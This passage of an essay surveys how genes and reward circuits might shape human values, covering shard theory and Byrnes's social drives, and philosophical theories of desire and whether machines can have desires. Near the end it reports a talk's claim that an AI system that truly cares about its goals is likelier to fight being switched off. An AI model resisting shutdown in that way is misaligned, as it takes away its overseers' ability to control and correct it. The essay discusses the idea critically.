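1. The cortex, which probably holds most of what a person knows, starts out with random connections.
2. A child's concept of death therefore forms at no predictable place and in no predictable code. Even the broad area that handles language varies between people.
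3. Genes can connect a detector only to something with a predictable location, such as the nerve cells that carry signals out of the eye.
4. So genes can't specify a circuit that becomes active when a person thinks about death and stays quiet otherwise.
5. Without such a circuit, genes can't directly make people afraid of death.

Turner applies the same reasoning to many other thoughts. He thinks no inborn circuit detects that someone is thinking about her family, considering an affair or looking at a person of higher status. He accepts that genes could build a detector for cute faces, since such a detector needs only signals from the eye.

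A circuit could find the concept of a person by its position if that concept always developed in the same place relative to the areas that detect shapes. Turner infers that probably no circuit works this way, because people blind from birth develop very different functional areas. Such a circuit would miss their concept of a person, and they would lose whatever concern for others depended on it.

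He first put the chance that genes reach such concepts at about 4%, then raised it to 8% and lowered it to 3%. In October 2024 he raised it to 30% because of gradient routing, a technique that makes an artificial network store what it learns from certain data in a chosen part of the network. If brains do something similar, some concepts may form in predictable places.

Byrnes starts from the same difficulty in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). He calls it a symbol grounding problem, the problem of how a symbol gets connected to what it stands for. On his account, a person's knowledge consists of unlabelled patterns in the cortex. One pattern in a woman's cortex might encode that Jun has just told her that Xiu thinks she is cute. The news pleases her, so something must connect the pattern to the inborn circuits behind the pleasure. Turner's essay mostly argues that genes don't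 make such connections directly, whereas Byrnes tries to work out how a brain could make them indirectly.

### Finding a concept by examples

Genes may not need to specify where in the brain a concept forms if they can supply a few examples of it. One reader of Turner's essay imagined a genome that encodes ten rough pictures of trees. Once the brain had matured, an inborn search could find the neuron that responded most strongly to the pictures and connect a reward to it. For the concept of death, the examples might be of something that follows severe illness, resembles dreamless sleep and stops a lion from being dangerous.

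In the same discussion, another commenter answered that adults often have to tell children that death is bad and isn't a long sleep. If the aversion were inborn, it should appear as soon as a child grasped the concept of death. A simpler explanation of the fear is that dying would prevent nearly everything else a person wants. Most people would also hate to have an arm turn into a balloon animal, and evolution can't have prepared them for that.

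A third commenter suggested a circuit that stores the face a baby sees most often and links it to reward. Turner accepted that genes could build this, but he doubted that it would locate the child's concept of family. If a nurse spent more time with the baby than the parents did, the circuit would store the nurse's face.

### The evidence from heritability

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that human values are partly heritable, meaning that genetic differences account for some of the differences in what people value. He argues that if genes supplied only a few simple rewards that everyone shares, their influence should fade after birth as experience takes over. But the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise between childhood and adulthood. Miller adds that genes reliably produce hearts and spines without scanning the finished structures.

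The comparison with the heart misses Turner's point. His argument is about how an inborn circuit connects to something a person learns, and a heart can work without such a connection.

Heritability is the better objection, but Byrnes answers that people's reward circuits differ. If one girl gets more pleasure from novelty and another from order, each will gradually find the friends, jobs and opinions that suit her. Identical twins have similar circuits, so they will tend to end up with similar ones. Heritability would then rise with age even if no gene specified any opinion. Byrnes imagines a child with an inborn leaning towards authoritarian politics who has never heard anyone argue for it. He admits that he doesn't know what kind of reward circuit would produce such a leaning, which leaves a gap in his answer.

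Both sides expect genes to produce differences in values, so we can't tell from heritability alone which is right. It would be more useful to know whether genes influence a narrow opinion only through broad traits, such as fearfulness, or in some more specific way.

### Chicks, faces and crude detectors

Miller also points to an idea from Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, that the genome can leave out whatever the environment reliably provides. In imprinting, for example, a gosling tends to follow a large moving thing that it sees soon after hatching, and then stays close to it. The gosling needs only a rough detector for the right sort of thing and a way to learn the details, rather than an inborn picture of its own mother, because in nature the thing it sees is nearly always its mother. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz got goslings to follow him instead.

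Newborns have an inborn detector that draws their attention to faces, and it may respond to little more than a few blobs in the right arrangement. But each time it turns a baby towards a face, her cortex gets practice with expressions, voices and moods, and over the years she builds a rich concept of a person. The crude detector is often active while she uses that concept, so a learning circuit can connect the two. Genes can then attach motivation to the concept without specifying where in the brain it forms.

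This is close to the proposal about ten pictures of trees, except that the pictures come from the world. It also leads to mistakes. Byrnes notes that an inborn spider detector would react to centipedes and miss a funny-looking spider that kept still. There is still dispute about how abstract a concept the brain can find using such crude labels. A face detector might lead to the concept of a friend, but it is less obvious what would lead to the concept of justice.

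### Shard theory

In 2022, Turner and Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, proposed an answer they call shard theory. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, they treat a value as a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts.

In Pope and Turner's best-known example, a nine-month-old baby waves her arms about and happens to get the straw of a juice pouch into her mouth. The sugar triggers an inborn reward, which strengthens whatever her brain was doing just before, including reaching for the pouch. The next time she sees one nearby, she is more likely to grab it. Once she can crawl, reward also strengthens crawling towards a pouch across the room. Later it strengthens thinking about where the pouches might be, which draws on her knowledge of the house. Pope and Turner call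 what she has learned a juice shard, and it is inactive while she is busy with her blocks.

Friendship can develop in the same way. In CHAI's example, a friend's smile triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. The resulting shard makes the person more inclined to spend time with the friend when the friend is nearby.

David Udell's overview *Shard Theory* (2022) suggests why people end up with so many different values. An inborn circuit can't identify which thought led to a reward, so it might strengthen everything new that the brain did in the last thirty seconds. If a girl's grandfather gives her a red lollipop after she asks politely, she may become slightly fonder of politeness, her grandfather and red things. The preferences that keep leading to rewards will keep getting stronger.

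Udell also uses the theory to explain why most people avoid heroin, even though they know it would strongly activate their reward circuits. When Ruth considers trying it, she decides based on the values she has now, including her love for her daughter. She can foresee that a heroin habit would serve none of them. Someone who planned only to get as much reward as possible would find the drug much harder to turn down. Turner has argued more generally that agents trained by reward need not aim at reward.

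One criticism is that the theory makes adults seem too much like the baby. People learn by imitation, instruction and reasoning as well as by conditioning, and most of the concepts behind their long-term plans probably come from what others have told or shown them. They can also direct their attention deliberately. A juice pouch can catch a thirsty woman's eye without any effort, but she can also decide to keep her eyes on a lecture. If she remembers that the juice belongs to a colleague, she will probably leave it alone.

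The decision to leave the juice may come from another shard, such as one for being considerate, but people can also take on a goal within seconds of hearing an instruction, as they did in the experiments with fractals. A theory in which values grow out of past rewards has to explain how one sentence can have the same effect as many rewards. Udell acknowledges the related problem that people get better with age at seeing which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes long afterwards, although inborn reward circuits should have no access to this wisdom. He thinks shard theory will probably turn out to be wrong, but that the alternatives also have little support.

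Experience can't fully explain which goals an agent develops either. A dog that grew up in Ruth's kitchen would become very interested in the fridge but wouldn't come to care about honesty. This is partly because of limits on what dogs can represent, but it may also depend on which rewards they are born with.

### Learning, steering and four social rewards

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and a steering subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering subsystem contains the innate drives and supplies the rewards that the learning subsystem learns from.

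The steering subsystem has no concept of a saxophone or a promotion, so it cannot by itself react to what a person knows. Byrnes thinks small learning circuits, which he calls short-term predictors, make this possible. When Ruth sees a spider, an inborn detector triggers a jolt of alarm. A predictor learns which patterns in her cortex accompany the jolt, and it can then trigger the alarm by itself. That is why she also jumps when someone tells her there is a spider behind her.

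In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that predictors must be able to trigger real rewards and punishments. If only the sight of a spider were punishing, Ruth could close her eyes and feel better, and she would soon learn not to mind spiders she couldn't see. With a predictor, believing that a spider is close is unpleasant even when she can't see it. Pleasant thoughts work the same way. If Ruth realises on the bus that a colleague's odd remark an hour ago was a compliment, she gets the reward at that moment.

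Byrnes proposes that a single inborn circuit produces four kinds of social reward. Which one a person gets depends on whether she sees the other person as friend or enemy, and whether that person is thinking about her.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about her |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: she wants the friend to be happy | Approval Reward: she wants the friend to think well of her |
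| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: she wants the enemy to suffer | Provocation Reward: she wants to pick a fight |

Byrnes gives no formula for the circuit, but a simple one that fits his description is

$$r = a \, f \, p$$

Here $p$ is how pleased the other person seems, and is negative if they seem unhappy. $f$ is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and $a$ is the brief surge of bodily arousal that reflects how much seems to be at stake. Suppose Ruth feels equally friendly towards her neighbour and her boss, so $f$ is 0.5 for both, but $a$ is 1 for the neighbour and 4 for the boss. If both give her a smile with $p$ at 1, the neighbour's smile is worth 0.5 and the boss's is worth 2. The same smile from a rival with an $f$ of −0.5 and an $a$ of 1 is worth −0.5. The real relation can't be quite this simple, since Byrnes thinks very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself.

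### From a friend's smile to pride in honesty

Ruth's daughter, now nine, admits to her friend Amina that she tore Amina's book. Amina, who had been blaming her little brother, looks up and smiles with relief. On Byrnes's account, several things then happen in less than a second.

Amina's face activates an inborn detector, which turns the girl's eyes and attention to Amina. The detector also switches on a signal in the steering subsystem that roughly means "thinking of another person". This signal briefly stops the girl from attending to her own body. During that time, the part of her cortex that represents feelings no longer has to match what her body feels, so it settles on a feeling that fits the person she is looking at. Because Amina looks pleased, that feeling is pleasure.

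A predictor that learned from the girl's own pleasure now signals pleasure. The "thinking of another person" signal is also on, so the steering subsystem treats the pleasure as someone else's. Because Amina is a friend, the girl gets a reward.

If these rewards came equally often whenever Amina was happy, the girl would mostly learn to want Amina to be happy. But a face affects the girl especially strongly when it turns towards her, and a person who turns towards her is usually thinking about her. Many of her rewards therefore come when a friend is pleased with *her*, and she learns to want that too. So Byrnes doesn't need to assume a separate inborn detector for approval, which would have to recognise what another person is thinking.

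Learning also attaches value to what led to the reward, in this case owning up. One smile won't make her honest, especially if she sometimes gets a smile for a convincing lie. Consistent approval from people she admires matters more. If Ruth and Amina both admire honesty, the girl will often find it rewarding when they see her being honest.

The last step doesn't require anyone else to be present. Because thoughts can trigger rewards, the girl can imagine how she would look to Amina and feel a faint version of the same pleasure. Byrnes calls this pride, and he wouldn't be surprised if some people did it 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. A few years later, she finds a wallet on an empty street and hands it in, and she likes being the sort of person who does that.

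Byrnes describes another route to the same pride, using himself as the example. He hates confusion and enjoys understanding things, and neither feeling depends on other people. He thinks these feelings can lead someone to admire people who are clear and truthful, and then to take pride in being like them.

By the time she hands in the wallet, honesty may be one of the girl's final goals. Approval helped produce that goal, but she isn't acting honestly to get approval, since she doesn't expect anyone to find out. Still, Byrnes thinks a desire persists only while it matches a lasting pattern in a person's rewards. If everyone she admired began to sneer at honesty, her pride in it might fade over the years.

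### What is known and what is conjecture

Byrnes says he is sure about inborn detectors and predictors, fairly confident about how the brain reads other people's feelings, and much less sure about the particular social drives.

Some parts of the account have direct neural evidence. The isolation neurons that Liu and colleagues found show that a mouse's hypothalamus contains a drive for company. The locus coeruleus, a tiny brainstem region, can raise and lower arousal within half a second, as the account requires. But Byrnes can only guess where the "thinking of another person" signal is, and as far as he knows nobody has found neurons that track friends and enemies. He also has no firm view on how the brain would briefly cut off attention to the body.

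Experiments on behaviour are suggestive at best. Byrnes cites one in which rats freed other rats from restraints only when they felt friendly towards them. This fits a circuit with a setting for friend or enemy, but he says the rats may simply find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding.

USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, reports that its psychologists ran an experiment in which another person's joy became linked to a reward for the participant. Participants came to care more about that person, and the effect lasted after the rewards stopped. If their concern had depended entirely on the rewards, we would expect it to fade. Byrnes could say that the rewards made the other person seem more like a friend, and that Sympathy Reward then sustained the concern. But the learned association might also just have faded slowly.

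The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that empathy needs no special circuit, because a brain that has learned to predict its own rewards will naturally apply those predictions to other people in similar situations. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that the situations aren't so similar, and that people easily learn to feel differently about things as alike as tofu and feta. Suppose Amina's bleeding knee upsets the girl at first because it reminds her of hurting her own. The girl feels no pain when Amina is hurt, so the upset should fade as quickly as the fridge sound lost its value once the juice stopped. If nothing else kept it going, children would get used to their friends' injuries much faster than they seem to.

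Moral motivation may also have its own mechanisms. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a proposed norm system, a set of mechanisms that lead people to learn their society's rules, obey them and punish those who don't. This would explain why people punish even harmless violations, such as wearing the wrong clothes. One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that Approval Reward explains punishment less well. Punishing a liar earns approval only if people already see punishment as a sign that someone values honesty, so the practice has to start some other way.

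Byrnes answered that it could start with ordinary conflicts. If one sister wants pizza, the other wants sushi and their parents will buy only one, each girl begins to treat the other a little like an enemy. Everyone learns from such quarrels that people get angry with those who oppose what they like. Getting angry with liars then becomes a way to show a love of honesty. The norm system would also somehow have to identify which learned patterns in the cortex are rules, a difficulty that Approval Reward avoids.

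### Whether sympathy is really altruistic

If the girl gets a reward whenever Amina is happy, her concern for Amina might seem ultimately selfish. The seventeenth-century writer La Rochefoucauld took this view of all love, calling it a kind of bargain in which we always hope to gain something. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, Batson (2009) defends the opposite view, the empathy-altruism hypothesis, which holds that feeling sympathy or tenderness for someone in need produces a motive whose ultimate goal is that person's welfare.

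Sympathy Reward doesn't by itself support La Rochefoucauld's view, because a reward can cause the girl to want something without itself being what she wants. What people do when they can escape is more revealing. If the girl only wanted to stop the bad feeling Amina's tears give her, she could walk away, which is often easier than helping.

Byrnes thinks that Sympathy Reward gives people a motive to look away from suffering. They can also avoid the discomfort by deciding that the sufferer is an enemy, unimportant, not quite a person or really doing fine. In his view, people dehumanise others partly because sympathy is unpleasant. He is more puzzled by why people ever keep looking. He suggests that anxiety holds their attention, that they enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate, and that love may be a separate drive. Batson's hypothesis explains this more directly, by proposing that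 people want the sufferer to be better off, which looking away won't achieve. The two accounts are compatible, since social rewards could give people this goal.

### Hunger strikes, celibacy and mathematics

People have pursued goals that seem to go against every innate drive. Prisoners have starved themselves to death for a cause. Monks and nuns have given up sex for life, and martyrs have died rather than renounce a belief. Others have given a kidney to a stranger or spent decades on a problem in number theory.

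In one sense, a hunger striker overrides an innate drive. If the homeostatic formula squares the distance from a set point of 10, falling from 10 to 8 brings a penalty of 4, and falling from 4 to 2 brings a penalty of 28. To keep fasting, she needs motives that outweigh this growing penalty, but those motives may come from her innate social drives. She may be angry about how the guards treat her friends, admire earlier strikers and feel ashamed at the thought of giving up.

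To override innate drives in a stronger sense, she would need a motive that didn't develop from any of them. Hume's opponents think that a belief about what is right could supply one. Their case would be stronger if they found someone who stuck to a principle even though it brought her no satisfaction, relieved no suffering that moved her, and won her no approval, real or imagined. The last condition is very hard to check. Byrnes notes that people can care how Jesus or a cartoon character would judge them, so even a dissenter whom everyone despises may imagine someone approving of her.

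This is also a weakness of his account, because someone can always suggest an imaginary admirer after the fact. Other parts are easier to test. Byrnes claims that inborn social drives can respond directly only to what other people seem to feel, not to what they see or think. He also predicts that someone who barely reacts to people in the distance but reacts strongly to eye contact will care more about admiration than about other people's welfare.

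People can choose celibacy despite an innate drive for sex because it is one drive among many, and a monastery offers company, approval and a sense of purpose. There may be no innate drive to have descendants, since "descendant" is another learned concept that genes can't easily build a drive around.

Rewards can motivate even martyrdom, though a learner can't collect any after death, because thoughts about the choice are rewarding or punishing before the person decides. A woman may feel shame when she imagines renouncing her faith and pride when she imagines refusing. She also can't have learned from experience that dying for a cause brings no further rewards.

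Helping strangers takes some reasoning as well as sympathy. Byrnes thinks a principle such as preventing the suffering of any sentient being appeals to people largely because of Sympathy Reward. If they accept the principle, it applies even to people they will never meet. Sympathy alone would give Ruth a reason to slip a happiness drug into a gloomy friend's tea. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward usually prevents such acts, presumably because the friend would be furious.

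A love of mathematics could grow out of curiosity and a dislike of confusion, with some help from the admiration of other mathematicians. Approval Reward puts few limits on what people admire, and Byrnes expects groups to come to care deeply about fairly arbitrary things. If Ruth's daughter had grown up among people who revered sand-counters, she might now count grains for hours on an empty beach and be proud of it.

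## What a desire is, and whether it needs a brain's reward system

A machine could also count grains of sand on an empty beach. Whether it would want to count them, as Ruth's daughter would, depends on what a desire is. It may well want to if a desire is only a disposition to act. But if a desire requires pleasure, or a reward system like a human's, the machine could count the grains without wanting anything.

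### Acting without wanting, and wanting without acting

According to the action theory, the most widely held theory of desire, Ruth wants tea if she is disposed to do whatever she believes will get her some. Without the reference to belief, a woman who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The theory still has trouble with some cases. A nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault may become more likely to serve that way, though he doesn't want to double-fault. Some action theorists answer that a desire is a state whose *function* is to produce action, and the player's belief does not have that function.

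The philosopher Warren Quinn's best-known counterexample is a man, now known as Radioman, who tries to turn on every radio he sees that is off. He doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, quotes Quinn's verdict that this state gives the man no reason to turn on a radio, even when he would lose nothing by it. If desiring something for its own sake always gives a person some reason to act, Radioman has no desire to turn on radios. It isn't obvious that the action theorist can avoid this problem by appealing to function, since turning on radios could be the function of Radioman's state. The action theorist could instead say that Radioman has a real desire that gives him no reason to act.

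Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers raise the opposite problem. These imaginary creatures are intelligent, rooted to the ground and fascinated by the local weather, but incapable of any behaviour. It seems that they could still want the sun to come out. David Lewis's madman feels pain just as we do, but it moves him to keep his hand over a flame. Smithies thinks the madman wants the pain to stop, like anyone else, but that the connection between his desires and his actions is faulty.

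### Pleasure in what one imagines

Strawson was drawn to the idea that desiring something means being disposed to feel pleased when one believes one has it. Smithies objects that some desires disappear once a person expects to satisfy them. A woman might long to see an obscure sport again only while she is unsure whether she ever will, and lose interest as soon as someone hands her a ticket. He proposes that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when one *imagines* having it, or displeasure when one imagines not having it. By this test, the woman and the Weather Watchers have desires, but Radioman does not.

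Smithies also applies the theory to Berridge's experiments, in which rats came to "want" food without liking it more. If the rats take no pleasure in the prospect of eating, he thinks they are like Radioman and don't desire the food.

The theory has some odd consequences. A man who enjoys daydreaming about leaving his family to live in the woods has some desire to do it, though Smithies adds that it may be far too weak to act on. Someone who does his duty without any pleasure in the thought of it has no desire to do it, and acts only because he believes it is right. Smithies accepts this and gives up the Humean theory of motivation, which counts heavily against his view for anyone who finds the Humean theory plausible.

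The theory makes it harder for a machine to count as having desires. Many philosophers think that a feeling can't be defined purely by its causes and effects, because we can coherently imagine something that behaves as if it were in pain but feels nothing. If they are right, and desire consists in a disposition to feel pleasure, then desire can't be defined that way either. A robot could then do everything Ruth does for her daughter without wanting any of it. The theory also excludes some animals. Smithies says that a creature that feels pleasure but can't imagine how things might be otherwise has likes and dislikes but no desires.

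### Looking for desire in the brain

Timothy Schroeder proposed a different theory in 2004 and developed it with Nomy Arpaly in a 2014 book. They treat desire much as chemists treat water. People recognized water as the clear, wet, drinkable stuff, and chemists then discovered that it is H₂O. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, calls this method natural kindism. A philosopher using it starts with what people ordinarily associate with desire, chiefly that it moves them to act on purpose, and looks for whatever does that in the brain. If a similar system does it in all humans, or in several species, the philosopher identifies desires with states of that system, so whatever scientists then learn about the system is also true of desires.

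The method can also show that a word covers more than one kind of thing. Paul Griffiths argued that anger and some other basic emotions share one kind of mechanism, while the more complicated emotions depend on another. He compared "emotion" to "jade", a word that turned out to cover two different minerals, and concluded that scientists should stop using "emotion" as the name of one kind.

In Schroeder's reading of the neuroscience, the dopamine reward system is a cause of both pleasure and motivated action, so it is a good candidate for the desire behind them. Arpaly and Schroeder therefore hold that wanting something for its own sake is treating it as a reward, in the sense that getting it triggers reward learning. In their example, an inexperienced dancer named Juan steps back in sync with his partner, and she smiles. If his brain responds with a learning signal, he wanted the smile or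 something it stands for, such as her approval.

Ruth's desire to be a good parent lasts for decades, far longer than a momentary burst of dopamine. Schroeder therefore identifies the desire with an organisation of the system in which thoughts or perceptions of her daughter doing well would contribute to reward signals. Pober compares this to a light bulb, which is still there when it is off.

On this theory Radioman has no desire to turn on radios, because a disposition to press buttons isn't enough. Pober notes in passing that Radioman would be more troublesome if his reward system did send the right signal when a radio came on, but nothing else about him changed and he was still indifferent to music, news and sound.

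### Katz on two senses of "reward"

In a 2005 review of Schroeder's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Leonard Katz objects that one of the arguments for its theory uses "reward" in two senses. According to the argument, reinforcement learning theory explains what a reward is, and being rewarded means being given something one desires, so reinforcement learning theory should also explain what desire is. The first premise uses the technical sense, in which a reward is whatever strengthens the behaviour that came before it. The second uses the ordinary sense, in which a reward is something a person deserves or has knowingly worked for. If Ruth promises her daughter a trip to the zoo for tidying her room, the trip is an ordinary reward even if it never changes the girl's habits. A warm radiator that gradually trains the girl to sit in one chair is a technical reward, although she did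 nothing to earn it and may not have noticed.

This undermines the argument that relies on the word. It weakens the argument from causes less, because whatever we call the system, we can still ask whether it produces what we associate with desire. Katz doubts that argument too, because dopamine neurons also respond to novelty and uncertainty, and 14% of those in the midbrain respond to unpleasant stimuli such as pain, at least when controlling them seems possible. He also suspects that reward, pleasure and action influence one another in loops, in which case no single system comes first and causes the rest.

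Katz also objects to Schroeder's account of hunger. Schroeder classes the desire for food as instrumental because it rises and falls with appetite. On his view, a hungry person has an unconscious desire for blood sugar and other quantities to stay near their set points, and wants this for its own sake. Katz finds it hard to believe that a hungry child reaching for a roll wants it only as a means to keeping those quantities stable. His point applies to any attempt to infer people's final goals from the homeostatic formula, since the formula may explain why the roll is rewarding while the child may still want the roll for its own sake.

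### Reward expected or reward received

Pober accepts that desires are states of the reward system but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong states. He describes the system as tracking current reward and predicting future reward. They identify desires with the tracking of current reward, while he identifies them with the predictions. He introduces the difference with two examples. Marge is disgusted by the idea of frog legs but tries them out of politeness and loves them. Homer's mouth waters as he unwraps a chocolate bar he adored as a child, but he finds it much too sweet.

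| | Reward expected | Reward received | Did they want it beforehand? Arpaly and Schroeder | Did they want it beforehand? Pober |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marge's frog legs | None | High | Yes | No |
| Homer's chocolate bar | High | None | No | Yes |

Most people would probably side with Pober. Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that Marge had always wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do, while Homer wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed that the bar would supply it. Pober accepts that they can reply this way, so his argument doesn't depend on the diners.

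Pober's main argument is about timing. Desires make people try to get things before they have them. The signal for received reward can change only once the reward has arrived, which is too late to have started the action, whereas the signal for expected reward rises as soon as a cue appears. Arpaly and Schroeder might object that they are describing lasting desires, not the momentary ones that set off an action. Pober answers that if a momentary desire is the activation of some mechanism, the lasting desire has to be that same mechanism.

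Arpaly and Schroeder had considered this option and rejected it, because a prediction can be true or false and a desire can't. Pober replies that a belief and a desire can have exactly the same content, such as that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow. They differ in what one should do when the world doesn't match that content. If the morning turns out grey, one should drop the belief, but someone who wanted sun and owned a weather machine should switch it on.

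The two versions imply different judgments about blame. Suppose a dose of a drug gives a user a reward of 2, but his reward system has come to predict 10, and the prediction drives what he does. For Arpaly and Schroeder, his desire has a strength of 2, and the rest of the pull comes from a faulty prediction. They think people are to blame only for what their desires contribute, so he is less blameworthy than someone whose desire had a strength of 10. For Pober, the prediction is the desire, and its strength is 10, so this argument for blaming the user less fails, though Pober allows that there may be others.

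Both sides assume that addiction makes the brain overestimate the drug's reward. They draw on evidence from Berridge and Terry Robinson, who interpret it differently, and Pober says that he is translating their results into his own terms. If the drug's extra pull isn't a prediction, it is unclear whether his theory counts that pull as part of the desire.

### Desires without dopamine

Pober's theory stays very close to neuroscience, but he defines the reward system as a functional kind, by its inputs, its outputs and the calculation that connects them, without mentioning dopamine. In mammals, a midbrain circuit does this calculation, though he declines to say exactly which parts until neuroscientists settle their disagreements.

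A clock can run on a pendulum or a quartz crystal because keeping time is what makes something a clock. Philosophers call this multiple realization, and since the 1960s they have used it to argue that types of mental state are not types of brain state. If an octopus, an alien and a human can all be in pain, pain can't be a state of human nerve tissue. Likewise, if a desire is a state of a system that performs a certain calculation, anything that performs it in the right way can have desires, whether it runs on dopamine, some other chemical or silicon. So even the theory that ties desire most closely to the brain gives no reason to think that every agent with desires needs a brain like ours.

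Having a desire may still require learning from reward. In *Is "desire" a natural kind term?* (2005), Sinhababu, blogging as Neil the Ethical Werewolf, invented two species to test this. The Unconditionable are born able to do everything that humans have to learn. When they are in a certain state towards some outcome and believe that an action will bring it about, they take that action. They are delighted when they succeed and frustrated when they fail, but neither result ever strengthens or weakens any of their dispositions. The Creatures of Habit have reward systems just like ours, which strengthen their tics, but they never do anything *because* they believe it will get them what their brains treat as a reward.

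It seems to Sinhababu that the Unconditionable have desires and the Creatures of Habit don't, though he admits that he hasn't yet argued for this sufficiently. Schroeder's theory implies the reverse, and Pober's also requires a learning signal. An imaginary human case supports Sinhababu's view. If Ruth woke up tomorrow unable to learn anything more from reward, she would presumably still want her daughter to be well. A defender of either theory could answer that such intuitions are unreliable, since people were once sure that whales were fish. But people had no reason to give up that belief until biologists showed what whales share with other mammals, and it is hard to see what comparable discovery would show that the Unconditionable want nothing.

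A definition of desire can go wrong by including a detail that just happens to be true of humans. One of Sinhababu's readers compared this problem to a kind of chauvinism. Suppose all humans commit the gambler's fallacy, and psychologists build it into their theory of what a belief is. On that theory, a species that was just like us but didn't commit the fallacy would have no beliefs.

Pober's definition of the reward system may also be too specific for creatures that do learn. It includes a prediction error, but Jeong and colleagues reject the prediction-error account of how mice learn. If they are right, a strict reading of his theory implies that mice have no desires. It seems more sensible to loosen the definition to cover any system that comes to expect reward from whatever leads to it, by any method.

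Loosening it brings in some very simple systems. A programmer could write the fridge example in about ten lines of code. The program would compute a prediction error, but it is hard to believe that it would want juice. Arpaly, Schroeder and Pober could all say that it doesn't, because on their theories a desire needs a representation of the thing desired, and the number labelled "juice" stands for juice only because the programmer chose the label. Their reason for excluding the program would then come mostly from a theory of representation and very little from the learning rule.

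### Perhaps there is no one mechanism

The method assumes that something in the brain matches our ordinary idea of desire fairly closely. Hartner (2014), in *From desire to subjective value*, doubts this. In neuroeconomics, which combines economics with brain recordings, the obvious candidate for this match is subjective value. Researchers define it as the average firing rate of particular groups of neurons that predict what an animal will choose, such as those Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found in monkeys.

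Suppose desire is subjective value, and Ruth chooses the lemon cake over the carrot cake. Saying that she wanted the lemon cake explains little, because her neurons encode some subjective value for every option, including the ones she turns down. One can add that she wanted the lemon cake more, but Hartner would say that this explanation depends on a quantity from economics, and that the ordinary idea of desire contributes nothing to it. Identifying desire with utility, an economist's measure of how much someone prefers an option, also fails, because people's decisions in some well-known choices between lotteries violate the rules that utility has to obey.

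Hartner thinks the concept of desire is of no use in this science, but he doesn't conclude that desires are unreal. Even if desire doesn't match one set of neurons, it could still correspond to something larger, such as the way learning, valuing and planning work together.

Other philosophers define desire without appealing to a hidden mechanism. In *A Dispositional Approach to the Attitudes* (2013), Schwitzgebel argues that having an attitude mainly means being apt to behave, feel and think in the pattern that ordinary people regard as typical of it. His later blog post, *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024), applies this to desire and contrasts it with theories based on reward and learning. Someone who wants tea tends to make some, likes the thought of it, keeps thinking about it and believes it would be a good idea. On the action theory, only her tendency to make tea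 matters, whereas Schwitzgebel counts the whole pattern, which a person can match more or less well.

*What desires are, and are not* (Goldman 2017) defends a related view against Arpaly and Schroeder. It lists several criteria that together are enough for a typical desire, though none is necessary or sufficient by itself. The Unconditionable meet nearly all of these criteria, and Radioman meets about one. A machine that pursued an outcome flexibly but felt nothing would fall between them, and there might be no further fact about whether it *really* wanted that outcome.

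### Caring that is made of smaller carings

Many people feel that a machine's goals are hollow, however well it pursues them. *Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a philosophy talk, tries to explain this feeling by looking at what the machine is made of. The theory is named after the homunculus, a little person inside a person, and holds that an agent's complex desires about the world must be built from simpler desires in its parts. It draws on late work by the philosopher Daniel Dennett and on a book by Terrence Deacon.

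The talk compares a stereotypical corporation with a volunteer club, such as a choir. A corporation that replaces its accountant goes on pursuing profit, because its employees serve a goal that would be the same without them. But if a choir loses its Bach enthusiasts and gains some jazz singers, it will soon want to sing different things, because its goals are a compromise between what its members want. On this theory, a genuine mind is more like the choir.

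Faking success is also harder with goals of this kind. Someone could fake a corporation's one goal, profit, by altering a spreadsheet, but someone faking a concert would have to fool every singer in the choir. Ruth's body resembles the choir in some ways. Saccharin can taste like sugar to her, but it does nothing for her blood sugar, her thirst or her need for company. However, Keramati and Gutkin's formula combines all her bodily needs into one number that she tries to keep low, which makes her goal look more like the corporation's.

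The smallest carings can't all consist of smaller ones, so they must come from something else. Deacon starts with physical processes that use themselves up, as a candle flame does. Two such processes can limit each other so that both last longer, and he thinks purposes can arise from such beginnings. The important feature is that the parts actively work to keep the whole going. Living cells do this, while the parts of an ordinary computer mostly just resist wearing out.

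On this view, AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, doesn't care about winning, and according to the talk, the same may be true of language models. The requirement concerns how the parts work, not what they are made of, so a silicon machine could meet it. But its designers would have to build it very differently, and making it better at planning wouldn't be enough.

The theory would matter most for how people ought to treat machines, because something that really cares plausibly has interests. Smithies would also require that it be able to feel pleasure or displeasure. Mogensen disagrees, arguing that if it is good for an individual to get what it desires, then some individuals that cannot be conscious have a welfare too.

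The talk also concludes that a system indifferent to its goals is safer, because it seems more like a tool and easier to switch off, whereas one that really cares about its goals is more likely to fight for them. This is less convincing, because how hard a system pursues a goal can depend on its planning alone. AlphaGo is extremely hard to beat even though, on this theory, it doesn't care about winning.

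## Whether these mechanisms limit the goals of agents in general

If AlphaGo's designers had rewarded it for losing, the same learning method would presumably have produced an expert at losing. Cases like this suggest a simple argument that there is no limit on the goals an agent can have. The learning method doesn't depend on what the reward function rewards, so a designer can replace the function and get an agent that pursues something else. Hunger and the need for company would then be motives that evolution happened to give humans, and other agents could lack them.

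### Replacing the reward function

Byrnes applies this argument to brains. In his view, a squirrel's cortex learns in roughly the same way as a human's, and squirrels end up burying nuts largely because their brainstems reward it. He divides the drives that an artificial agent might have into three groups:

- drives that a learner may need in order to become intelligent at all, such as curiosity and perhaps a tendency to pay attention to people and language
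- all other human drives, including hunger, disgust, awe and the social drives behind guilt and love
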